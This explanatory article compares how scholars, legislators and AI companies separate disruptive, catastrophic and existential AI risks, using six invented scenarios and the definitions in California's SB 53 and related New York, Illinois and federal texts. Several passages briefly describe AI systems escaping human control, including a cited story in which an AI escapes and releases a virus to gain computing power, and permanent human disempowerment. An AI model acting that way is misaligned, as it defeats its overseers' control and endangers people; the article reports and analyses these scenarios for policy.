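# Disruptive and catastrophic risks from advanced AI: how they are told apart and what follows for policy

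## What harms from AI are being compared?

Artificial intelligence can do harm on very different scales. People may lose their jobs, or markets may swing sharply. A weapon built with AI's help could kill millions, and humanity could even go extinct or permanently lose control of its own affairs. Researchers, legislators and AI companies sort these harms into classes because a government needs different tools to prepare for mass layoffs than to prevent human extinction.

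Disruptive risk is the chance that AI causes large harm to jobs, markets or institutions that society can absorb or repair. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large loss of life or property. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Catastrophic" is the least precise of these terms because people set very different thresholds for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, applies it to harms that affect roughly 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, and still allow recovery. Some laws, by contrast, set the threshold at a few dozen deaths.

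Much of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. "General-purpose" means one model can write a contract, debug a program and plan an experiment. Several US laws identify frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion).

These models now do long stretches of skilled work unaided. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, as Faisal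 (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The newest model from the developer Anthropic solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder in some respects. When the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

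Useful and dangerous abilities largely occur together in the same AI model. Anthropic, for example, offers one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available by application to organizations in those two fields.

### Six scenarios

The following cases are invented. They are not forecasts, and the numbers are there to make disagreements visible.

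- (A) AI displaces five million office workers in two years. Nobody dies directly.
- (B) An AI-assisted cyberattack on a power grid kills 60 people and destroys $2 billion of property.
- (C) A pandemic engineered with AI help kills 20 million people.
- (D) A small group uses AI to take lasting control of the world's governments, without mass killing.
- (E) Humanity dies out.
- (F) AI-run fraud takes $3 billion in a million small thefts.

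Most of these scenarios resemble harms already discussed in the literature. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, imagines that the arrival of very powerful AI has gone badly and considers what might have caused this. His possible causes include cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, AI systems that escape human control, and a few people seizing power. He also discusses the fear of a "permanent underclass" whose labour has lost its value, a much more extreme version of scenario A. He does not list petty fraud (scenario F) separately, but it would fit best in his "hot mess" category, where many setbacks combine to produce a disaster that nobody can trace to one event. He guesses that a bad outcome would most likely take this form, so it would be a mistake to treat F as trivial.

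Each scenario specifies an outcome and mostly leaves its cause open. Grey and Segerie also separate outcomes from causes, and sort causes into misuse (people deliberately do harm with AI), misalignment (AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted) and systemic effects, which emerge as AI spreads through an economy or a political system without anyone intending them. Extinction could result from a pathogen that somebody released on purpose or from AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. The job losses in A require neither a criminal nor a faulty model, since each of the five million dismissals could make sense to the employer concerned. This limits what inspecting a model can achieve. A tester can find out whether a model gives useful advice on making a virus, but can't learn from the model alone how many firms are about to replace their clerks with it.

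### Probability, severity, speed and recoverability

People who argue about which of these harms deserves attention are often judging them by different properties. One person may mean that a harm is likely, another that it would be severe, and a third that it would arrive too fast for anyone to react or could not be undone. These properties vary separately, so one is a poor guide to the others.

Probability is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. The length of the period matters because a 1% chance each year adds up to about 63% over a century, if the years are independent. None of the six scenarios comes with a probability, and the grid attack is no more likely because its harm is given precisely as "60 people and $2 billion".

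Evidence about AI capability helps in estimating how probable these scenarios are, but more for some than for others. An employer who replaces a clerk needs a system that gets the work right nearly every time, while an attacker who can keep trying needs it to work only once. A tool that succeeds on half its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. METR's headline time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, so it may be a better guide to what a persistent attacker can do than to what an employer can rely on. The horizon could be much shorter at the success rate an employer needs. Faisal also describes a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. At an 80% success rate on real-world tasks, Naam put the horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. These figures are not directly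 comparable with METR's working week, because the tasks differ as well as the success rate, but they are still a reason not to infer the probability of scenario A directly from METR's trend.

Barak points out that an attacker using a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon must obtain materials, then make and distribute the weapon, all without being noticed. Such attacks are very rare, while cyberattacks are common. A model that gets better at computer work therefore raises the probability of the cyberattack more directly than that of the engineered pandemic, although Barak also thinks that lack of information holds attackers back most with biological weapons.

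Severity is how much harm an event does if it happens. People can estimate it without agreeing on the odds: two people who disagree sharply about whether an attack on the power grid is coming can still work out together how much damage it would do. The US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks.

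A harder problem with severity is choosing the unit. The fraud in F is worse than the grid attack in dollars ($3 billion against $2 billion), but it adds nothing to a count of deaths. The dollar total also hides how the loss affects different households. The average theft is $3,000, which some households would recover from in a few months and others would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses part of this problem by separating how badly a harm hurts each person from its scope, which is how many people it reaches and over how many generations. On that scheme, F is broad and mostly endurable, while B is narrow but fatal for 60 people.

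A death count may not settle whether a scenario passes Grey and Segerie's 10% line, because the line refers to people affected. The 20 million deaths in scenario C are about a quarter of one percent of humanity, and fewer than half of the 50 to 100 million that Grey and Segerie give for the 1918 influenza. But a pandemic that killed 20 million people would make many more ill and close schools and businesses on several continents, so whether C passes the line depends on what "affected" includes.

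Probability and severity are often combined by multiplying them to get an expected loss. Suppose, for illustration, that the pandemic in C has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then 20,000 deaths a year. A fault in a common machine that reliably killed 20,000 people every year would have the same expected loss, but it would be a very different problem to govern. Regulators could study the machine's victims, change the design and see deaths fall. With the pandemic, they would probably have no deaths to study for a long time, and then millions at once. Expected loss also leaves out whether society could recover.

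Speed is the time between the first visible sign of a harm and its full extent. An attack on a grid might take hours and a pandemic months, while the layoffs in scenario A take two years. Scenario E has no stated speed, and writers who fear that outcome disagree about how quickly it would happen. Barak compares two stories in which humans lose control. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a single AI system escapes, releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a series of models each help to build the next, and trust erodes with each new model. Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it relies less on a sudden jump in capability. He also expects that people on such a path would see warning signs. If he is right,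 the outcome would be just as severe but much easier to prevent.

A slow harm can still be hard to manage if governments respond even more slowly. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 and slowly to climate change, and he suspects that AI may resemble climate change: "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not". At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold over the two years of scenario A. The trend may not hold, and METR had to estimate most of the human completion times in its newer tasks. But if a legislature took two years to pass a bill on office automation, the technology could easily have changed too much by then for the bill to fit it.

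Recoverability is whether a society can return to a comparable or better condition after a harm. It is easy to confuse with severity because extinction, the worst imaginable case, is both extremely severe and impossible to recover from. Europe recovered from the Black Death even though it killed a third of the population. The takeover in D involves no mass killing, but its victims' descendants might live under it forever. Grey and Segerie accordingly list the Black Death among catastrophes and a "stable unremovable totalitarian regime" among existential risks.

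Scenario E is the only one of the six that is indisputably irrecoverable. Whether D is irrecoverable depends on whether the takeover is "lasting", which nobody could check on the day it happened, because a regime that will fall in fifteen years may look exactly like one that never will. Even a collapse of civilization would probably not be permanent. Grey and Segerie note that a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds is possible but extremely improbable.

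A harm is recoverable in this sense if society can recover from it, even if some individuals never do. Restoring the grid in B does not undo the 60 deaths. A 57-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job in A may never earn as much again, even if overall employment returns to normal in five years. Recovery also depends on what people do afterwards. Barak thinks an underclass could not be permanent in a country that stayed democratic, because voters would force the government to act if economic pain were widespread. That seems plausible, though it leaves open how long they would have to wait. If Barak is right, recovery from A also depends partly on D not having happened first.

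### Why the label matters to a legislator

Grey and Segerie defend ranking harms by severity as a way to "prioritize limited resources". For a legislator with a small budget, two aides who understand the subject and enough votes for one bill, the ranking largely determines what the bill will contain. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) traces this process in Anthropic's policy framework, which names four catastrophic threats (the misuse of biology, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, and AI research done by AI) and turns them into enforceable duties to test models, disclose the results and admit outside evaluators. Job loss is not among the four. Harms classed as disruptive tend to lead to better labour statistics, retraining and income support, which require other agencies and experts and compete for the same votes. A legislator who misclassifies a harm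 may therefore fund laboratory inspections when unemployment insurance was needed, or the reverse. Political attention is also scarce, and the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick believes that talk of doom draws it away from nearer dangers, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. A bigger budget would not remove the need to choose, because some remedies work against each other. Barak's example is access to the strongest models. Restricting it to governments and trusted parties makes an attack like B or C harder to carry out, but it also puts the most powerful AI in the hands of the few people best placed to attempt D.

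## How do analysts separate disruption, catastrophe and existential loss?

Researchers have proposed at least four rules that a legislator could use to sort the six scenarios. The rules classify an event by its deaths and financial losses, by the share of humanity it harms, by whether governments can cope with it, or by whether society could ever recover. All four count human extinction as a catastrophe or worse, and none counts $3 billion of petty fraud as one, but they classify the cases in between differently.

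### Deaths and dollars

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a Future of Humanity Institute essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, defines a global catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale. A major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage does not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if it spares some region entirely. The editors saw no need to draw an exact line within this thousandfold gap.

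That vagueness suited their purpose, which was to justify studying asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics as one field. Some of these hazards share a mechanism, since impacts, eruptions and nuclear war could all throw enough soot and aerosols into the air to change the climate. Work on all of them competes for the same scarce attention and money. A researcher choosing between asteroids and pandemics doesn't need to know whether a catastrophe begins at two million deaths or three. Still, readers seem to want a number. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, summarized the definition with the upper example, roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages, as the threshold.

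Both pairs of figures imply the same exchange rate, $1 million per death, so the rule can also cover harms that kill nobody. But it works poorly for job losses. Suppose each of the five million workers in scenario A loses $70,000 a year. The total is $350 billion a year, far above the lower figure, but the losses would have to continue for almost 29 years to reach $10 trillion. The $350 billion figure is also debatable. An earthquake destroys buildings, but when an AI system takes over a clerk's work, the work still gets done and the employer saves most of the salary, so the economy's total output may rise. The clerk's loss is real, but much of it is a transfer to somebody else. The $3 billion stolen in scenario F is also a transfer, because the thieves still have it. Comparisons with an earthquake and a pandemic give little guidance on how to count such transfers.

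### A share of humanity

Grey and Segerie use a threshold of roughly 10% of the world's population, similar to the one in an earlier report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016). According to Gizmodo, that report's definition covers events that would kill about one person in ten worldwide or do comparable harm. Grey and Segerie count people affected and also require wide geographical spread.

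Whether a definition counts people killed or people affected changes how some famous cases are classified. The 1918 influenza killed at most one person in twenty, according to HuffPost, well below a threshold of one death in ten. Grey and Segerie still list it as a historical catastrophe, which makes sense if everyone who fell seriously ill or lost a parent counts as affected. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearer one person in six, which would meet the threshold under either wording. None of the three epidemics would meet the stricter definition in *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, which requires the loss of 25% of the global population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

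The best argument for using a proportion is probably that a fixed number of deaths has less effect on a larger world. Ten million people were perhaps one in 40 of those alive when the Black Death struck. Today they are about one in 800, and many more people would be left to grow food, run hospitals and rebuild. However, a proportion of the whole world is a strange measure for a national legislature, since every person in Italy could die without the toll reaching even a tenth of the 10% threshold.

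### Whether governments can cope

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classify crises by who must respond. An emergency calls for a local response and a disaster for a regional one. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, has effects that are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged", and causes large-scale losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond and ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

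Drexel and Withers wrote for national security officials, who they thought were overlooking catastrophes. Public debate had concentrated instead on the bias and discrimination that AI systems already cause and on the possibility that AI will end humanity. They also complained that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" inconsistently and sometimes interchangeably, which they called perhaps the most confusing part of the public debate. Experts disagree sharply about the risk of extinction, so an official who treats the two words as synonyms may dismiss an AI-assisted biological attack as equally speculative.

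Academic writers define these terms differently. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that global catastrophic risks "lack a single crisp definition". According to *The existential risk space of climate change*, writers treat existential risks either as a subset of global catastrophic risks or as another name for them. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the subset view, under which extinction is a catastrophic risk. The CNAS scale treats catastrophe and existential loss as separate steps, so extinction is not a catastrophic risk on that scale, and two writers could each use the terms consistently and still misunderstand each other.

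Drexel and Withers ask officials, companies and journalists for more precision, but their own scale doesn't clearly classify the grid attack in scenario B, which falls between a disaster and a catastrophe. A president would almost certainly take charge of the response to a cyberattack that killed 60 people, so it would go well beyond the regional level of a disaster. But 60 deaths and $2 billion are hardly "large-scale losses" for a big country, so the attack doesn't meet the full definition of a catastrophe either.

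The same event can also rank at different levels in different countries. Five million lost jobs would be about 3% of the US workforce, or roughly the entire workforce of Switzerland. The word "mismanaged" complicates the scale further, because a government could turn a catastrophe into a disaster by handling it well. Drexel and Withers seem to accept this, since they argue that AI catastrophes are especially likely to originate in China, partly because its government has a record of mismanaging crises and censoring information about accidents. A scale that depends on the quality of the response is useful to a government planning its own defences, but much less useful in a rule for AI developers, who would have to predict how well various governments would respond before they could classify a risk.

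Researchers who study natural disasters have used similar steps for decades, with more observable criteria. A speaker in Columbia University's *WTHC Season 2 Episode 4 Transcript*, from a public health podcast, gives the basic version: a house fire is an emergency, a tornado that forces a county to call in state resources is a disaster, and a catastrophe overruns the outside help as well. On that reasoning Hurricane Sandy was a disaster and Hurricane Katrina a catastrophe. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, in SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, listed six signs of a catastrophe:

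- Most or all of a community's buildings suffer heavy damage, including the bases of the emergency services.
- Local officials cannot do their usual jobs.
- Nearby communities cannot help, often because the same event has hit them too.
- Most everyday functions, such as work, schooling, electricity and phone service, stop at the same time.
- National media cover the event heavily and for longer, and rumours spread more.
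- National leaders become directly involved.

Ranking events by these signs can reverse their order by death count. Quarantelli classes Hurricane Hugo's impact on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, as a catastrophe, although it killed only a handful of people there. The hurricane destroyed or heavily damaged more than 90% of the island's homes, so displaced families could not move in with relatives nearby. He classes the 1985 Mexico City earthquake as a major disaster rather than a catastrophe. It killed thousands, but it destroyed less than 2% of the housing, and life went on almost normally in many neighbouring areas.

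Quarantelli's list fits AI risks only in part. Even the worst pandemic would not destroy buildings, although it could easily produce most of the other signs. Mass layoffs would produce hardly any of them apart from media coverage and political attention. He also did not settle how to classify deliberate attacks, which some scholars thought had distinctive characteristics and others classed as disasters.

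### Whether recovery is possible

The size of the toll matters much less in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The paper classifies harms by scope, which can be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

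Bostrom's endurable class includes terrible events, such as major global recessions, a conventional world war and "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade". He uses "endurable" to mean that humanity as a whole could eventually recover, not that such events are acceptable. He treats the remaining cases separately because they can happen only once. People cannot learn to manage them by trial and error, as they did with earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, which have happened many times.

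"Global" already covered humanity's successors as well as everyone alive. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) made this explicit by requiring that the harm reach all or almost all future generations. Bostrom also gave a second reason, from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years. Bostrom estimates that if at least a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, a billion years leaves room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length.

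Parfit's comparison depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Bostrom explicitly assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived, and whether or not that person's existence is already settled. If only people now alive count, the ranking reverses, because going from peace to 99% dead kills 99 times as many people as going from 99% to 100%. Someone with that view could still want a separate class for irreversible harms, since the argument about trial and error doesn't depend on future generations.

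The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* In *The precipice* (2020), Ord describes three ways this can happen: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a dystopia from which it never escapes. Ord does not mean "humanity" to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*, and Bostrom uses the word for all intelligent life that originates on Earth. If our species gradually evolved into something else that flourished, neither definition would necessarily count the change as a loss.

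Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also name three endpoints. Two of them, human extinction and irreversible civilizational collapse, closely match Ord's. The third is permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and every realistic way of regaining it. This differs from Ord's dystopia, a world with "little or no value". People who were healthy and prosperous but could never again overrule their machines would be disempowered, though many of them might not consider their lives dystopian. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that whether such a world should be classed with extinction is partly a moral judgement about how much self-government matters.

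They set no numerical threshold for collapse. An assessor has to name the functions that matter, measure how far they have fallen, and say what would count as restoring them. Permanence needs evidence of its own, because a society that has failed to recover by a certain date may still recover later. The point is easier to see in their breakdown of the probability. Writing Q for the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints after a civilization-scale catastrophe,

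P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe).

For example, if a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and humanity would then avoid all three endpoints in 99 cases out of 100, the first term is one in 10,000. Showing that an engineered pandemic is likely gives an estimate of P(catastrophe) but not of Q. The last term covers outcomes that involve no single disaster, such as a gradual surrender of decisions to AI systems.

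### The six scenarios under the four tests

The table uses deaths for the share of humanity and notes where counting people affected would change the answer.

| Scenario | Deaths or dollars | A tenth of humanity | State response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Five million office workers displaced | Undecided: between the two dollar figures | No | Depends on the country | Endurable |
| B. Grid attack: 60 deaths, $2 billion | No | No | Between disaster and catastrophe | Endurable |
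| C. Pandemic: 20 million deaths | Yes | No, but perhaps yes if counting people affected | Catastrophe | Endurable, unless it leads to permanent collapse |
| D. Lasting takeover without mass killing | Nothing obvious to count | No, but yes if counting people affected | No clear place | Existential if permanent |
| E. Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Existential | Existential |
| F. $3 billion of small frauds | No | No | At most many local emergencies | Endurable |

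The pandemic in C kills twice as many people as Bostrom and Ćirković's example of a catastrophe, but only about a fortieth of the number needed to reach a tenth of humanity. Any event that kills between 10 million and about 800 million people today meets the lower threshold but not the higher one. This range includes events as deadly as the 1918 influenza and both world wars. Analysts can therefore agree on the facts of a pandemic and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

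The tests differ most in how they classify the takeover in D. A count of deaths and dollars could rank it below the grid attack, since it kills few people and might leave the economy intact. It would affect everyone on Earth, so it easily passes Grey and Segerie's 10% line. It has no obvious place on the CNAS scale, which assumes that the state is the rescuer, because here the perpetrators control the state. They would certainly have overwhelmed every government's ability to respond, but civilization would not have collapsed and humanity would not be extinct. Only the recovery test classes permanent subjugation as comparable to extinction, and only if the regime really is permanent.

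Nobody could know on the day of the takeover whether the regime would last forever, so how analysts classify the takeover depends on how their definition handles uncertainty. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define such events by what actually happens or by what one could expect at the time. Suppose that on the day of the takeover the regime has a 70% chance of lasting forever. If expectations count, the existential catastrophe has arguably already happened, because most of the value that people could expect from the future is gone. If a revolt succeeds fifteen years later, humanity will have recovered from something that was supposed to be irrecoverable. Defining the event by what actually happens avoids that oddity but leaves the classification unsettled for as long as the regime lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki lean toward this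 second approach, treating a low chance of recovery as a measure of risk and not as the loss itself.

An essay from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy avoids the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" because what counts as either depends on long-term consequences "that are very hard to predict". It instead distinguishes Level 1 events, on the scale of hundreds of millions of people, from Level 2 events, which involve human extinction. These levels are much easier to apply when an event happens, but a bloodless takeover fits neither.

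Counting deaths and dollars is the most practical of the four approaches for a rule that must work before any harm occurs, because two officials with the same damage estimate will usually reach the same answer. But it excludes D, which may be among the worst outcomes on the list. The recovery test includes D but requires a forecast about the distant future. This trade-off probably explains why legislators prefer to count deaths and dollars, although some laws set the number of deaths low enough to include the grid attack, which is not clearly a catastrophe under any of the scholarly tests.

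### Sorting by cause

All four tests measure outcomes, but much of the AI literature sorts risks by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This resembles Grey and Segerie's division into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects, except that "malfunction" also includes systems that are simply unreliable. Chin describes the difference between misalignment and unreliability as one between competence and incompetence, since a model can succeed at something people did not want or fail at something they did. Chin also surveyed more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic and existential AI risks and judged their choice of categories "fairly subjective".

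The systemic heading draws partly on a 2019 argument by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. They thought the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents drew attention to the last link in the causal chain, such as the attacker or the faulty machine. They proposed a further category, structural risk, for harms that arise because AI changes the situation in which people and governments make decisions. Suppose AI gets much better at finding submarines in satellite and sonar data. Two nuclear powers might each begin to fear that the other could destroy its missiles in a first strike, and each might put its forces on higher alert. Nuclear war would then be more likely, even though nobody had misused the technology and it had worked perfectly.

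Structural risks are hard to trace because many small effects interact. Chin connects them with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, minor failures can combine into a major one even if each part seems to be working as intended. For example, a small delay in a highly optimized supply chain could set off responses elsewhere that worsen the resulting shortage. Chin also separates first-order effects of automation, such as mass unemployment, from second-order effects, such as the political instability that follows. How scenario A is classified therefore depends on whether later effects are counted. Five million layoffs are endurable in themselves, but they could help bring down a democratic government.

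Neither cause nor severity determines the other. Misuse alone could account for the thefts in F, the blackout in B, the pandemic in C and the takeover in D. The same outcome can also have different causes. Sixty people might die in a blackout because criminals attacked the grid, because an AI system that balances electricity supply made a mistake, or because several utilities' automated systems reacted to one another in unforeseen ways. All four severity tests give the same result in each case. Cause does affect the odds, since someone trying to kill millions is presumably more likely to do so than a random fault is, but a regulator can infer very little from the label "misuse" about how bad things could get.

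Cause is a better guide to the remedy. Identity checks on customers and monitoring for malicious use could stop the criminals, while testing and analysis of past failures could catch the mistake. Somebody has to study all the utilities together to prevent the blackout that results from interacting systems, because each system might pass every test on its own.

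## How do laws and AI companies define catastrophic risk?

Scholars mostly define a catastrophe by its outcome and leave the cause open. US legislators' definitions require both that the risk be large enough and that the harm come about in one of a few listed ways.

New York and Illinois have adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 almost word for word, and two federal proposals start from it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and presented it as a blueprint for other states. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

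### California's definition, piece by piece

The full wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the statute. In outline, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

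- gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers the risk of harm, so it can apply before anyone is hurt. A company whose model could coach an amateur through making a nerve agent may have a catastrophic risk even if no customer has ever asked the model to do so. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "material", so two companies could agree that the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 and disagree about whether the law covers it. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or deploying the model. An unreleased model therefore counts too, since thieves might steal it or it might cause harm while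 the company's own staff are using it.

Under California's law, a model can materially contribute to a harm without being its main cause. Suppose a terrorist group's chemist makes a chemical weapon in a rented laboratory, and a chatbot solves one difficult step in the synthesis. The chatbot's help could be a material contribution even though the chemist did most of the work. The legislature didn't define the term, so a court would probably have to decide how much help is enough.

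Deaths and serious injuries are added together, and the total must be more than 50, so ten people killed and 41 seriously injured is enough. Property includes intangible property, such as data or money in an account, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If thieves use an AI system to empty a bank's accounts and the bank's share price then collapses, only the stolen money counts toward the $1 billion. Without that rule, a modest hack at a very large company could meet the threshold just by lowering its share price.

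The statute requires one of the three causes in addition to the casualty or damage threshold, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as alternatives to it. This makes the definition much narrower than the number 50 suggests. For example, the law seems to exclude the risk of a blackout that kills 60 people because an AI system balancing the electricity supply made a mistake. Nobody was building a weapon, the system didn't escape anyone's control, and an honest error is not murder or assault. The legislature's findings do mention "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses, but the legislature may have meant loss of control, which is the one kind of malfunction that the definition clearly covers.

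SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also depends on how much computing was used to train the model. It covers only frontier models, which must reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A model trained with half as much computing could help kill just as many people without posing a "catastrophic risk" under the statute. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law. The whistleblower protections in SB 53 are a partial exception. They repeat the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model", so an employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from one of its smaller models.

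Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the definition, but a company can't excuse its own chatbot's output by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The second exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, presumably to protect military and intelligence work. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, though this adds little to what the main definition already requires.

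### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

SB 53's predecessor, the 2024 bill SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. A general category covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass".

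Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 2025 hearing, quotes part of his veto message. In it, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to put their recommendations into law.

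The July draft set the casualty figure at more than 100. It was broader than the final law in several other respects. The harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the draft covered models that merely assisted in a cyberattack. It also covered models that committed any serious or violent felony with "limited human intervention", a looser condition than no meaningful oversight.

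By September the casualty figure had fallen to 50. A second analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, including new exemptions and tighter definitions. The list omits the lower casualty figure, since that change widened the definition of catastrophic risk.

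Halving the number brought some additional attacks under the definition. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, for example, killed about a dozen people and severely injured around 50. An attack of that size would meet the 50-person threshold but not the 100-person one. But few plausible attacks would hurt between 51 and 100 people, do less than $1 billion of damage and also have one of the listed causes. Removing "scheme, or course of conduct" and assistance with cyberattacks probably narrowed the definition far more than the lower number widened it.

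### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature first passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version used the term "critical harm", as SB 1047 had, and set the casualty threshold at 100. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, written while that version awaited the governor's signature, describes a stricter causal test than California's, under which the developer's actions had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of those actions. If a chatbot had helped with one step of a nerve agent's synthesis, the resulting harm might well not have met that test.

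*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amendment replaced the earlier text. The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same casualty and damage figures, single-incident requirement, three causes and three exclusions as SB 53's. A separate section excludes lost share value from the damage count. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

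Illinois followed with SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026. The engrossed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also follows California's definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted law closely tracks the other two states' definitions and thresholds. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's regulatory studies center, thinks the three laws look intentionally coordinated. Because the laws are similar, developers don't have to assess the same model against three different ideas of catastrophe, but any gap in California's wording is also repeated in the other two laws.

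In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It kept the state laws' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but left out the words "single incident", a difference the Future of Privacy Forum noted in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The draft required only that the harm occur "as a result of" what a frontier model did, so many small losses could presumably be added together to reach the thresholds.

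The draft also replaced material contribution with "as a result of", which may be harder to prove because it suggests that the harm would not have happened without the model. But the draft kept only the exclusion for lawful federal activity, and its definition of property didn't rule out lost share value. For weapons, it replaced "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available". A model that gave a would-be poisoner simple but secret information would meet the federal wording but might not meet California's.

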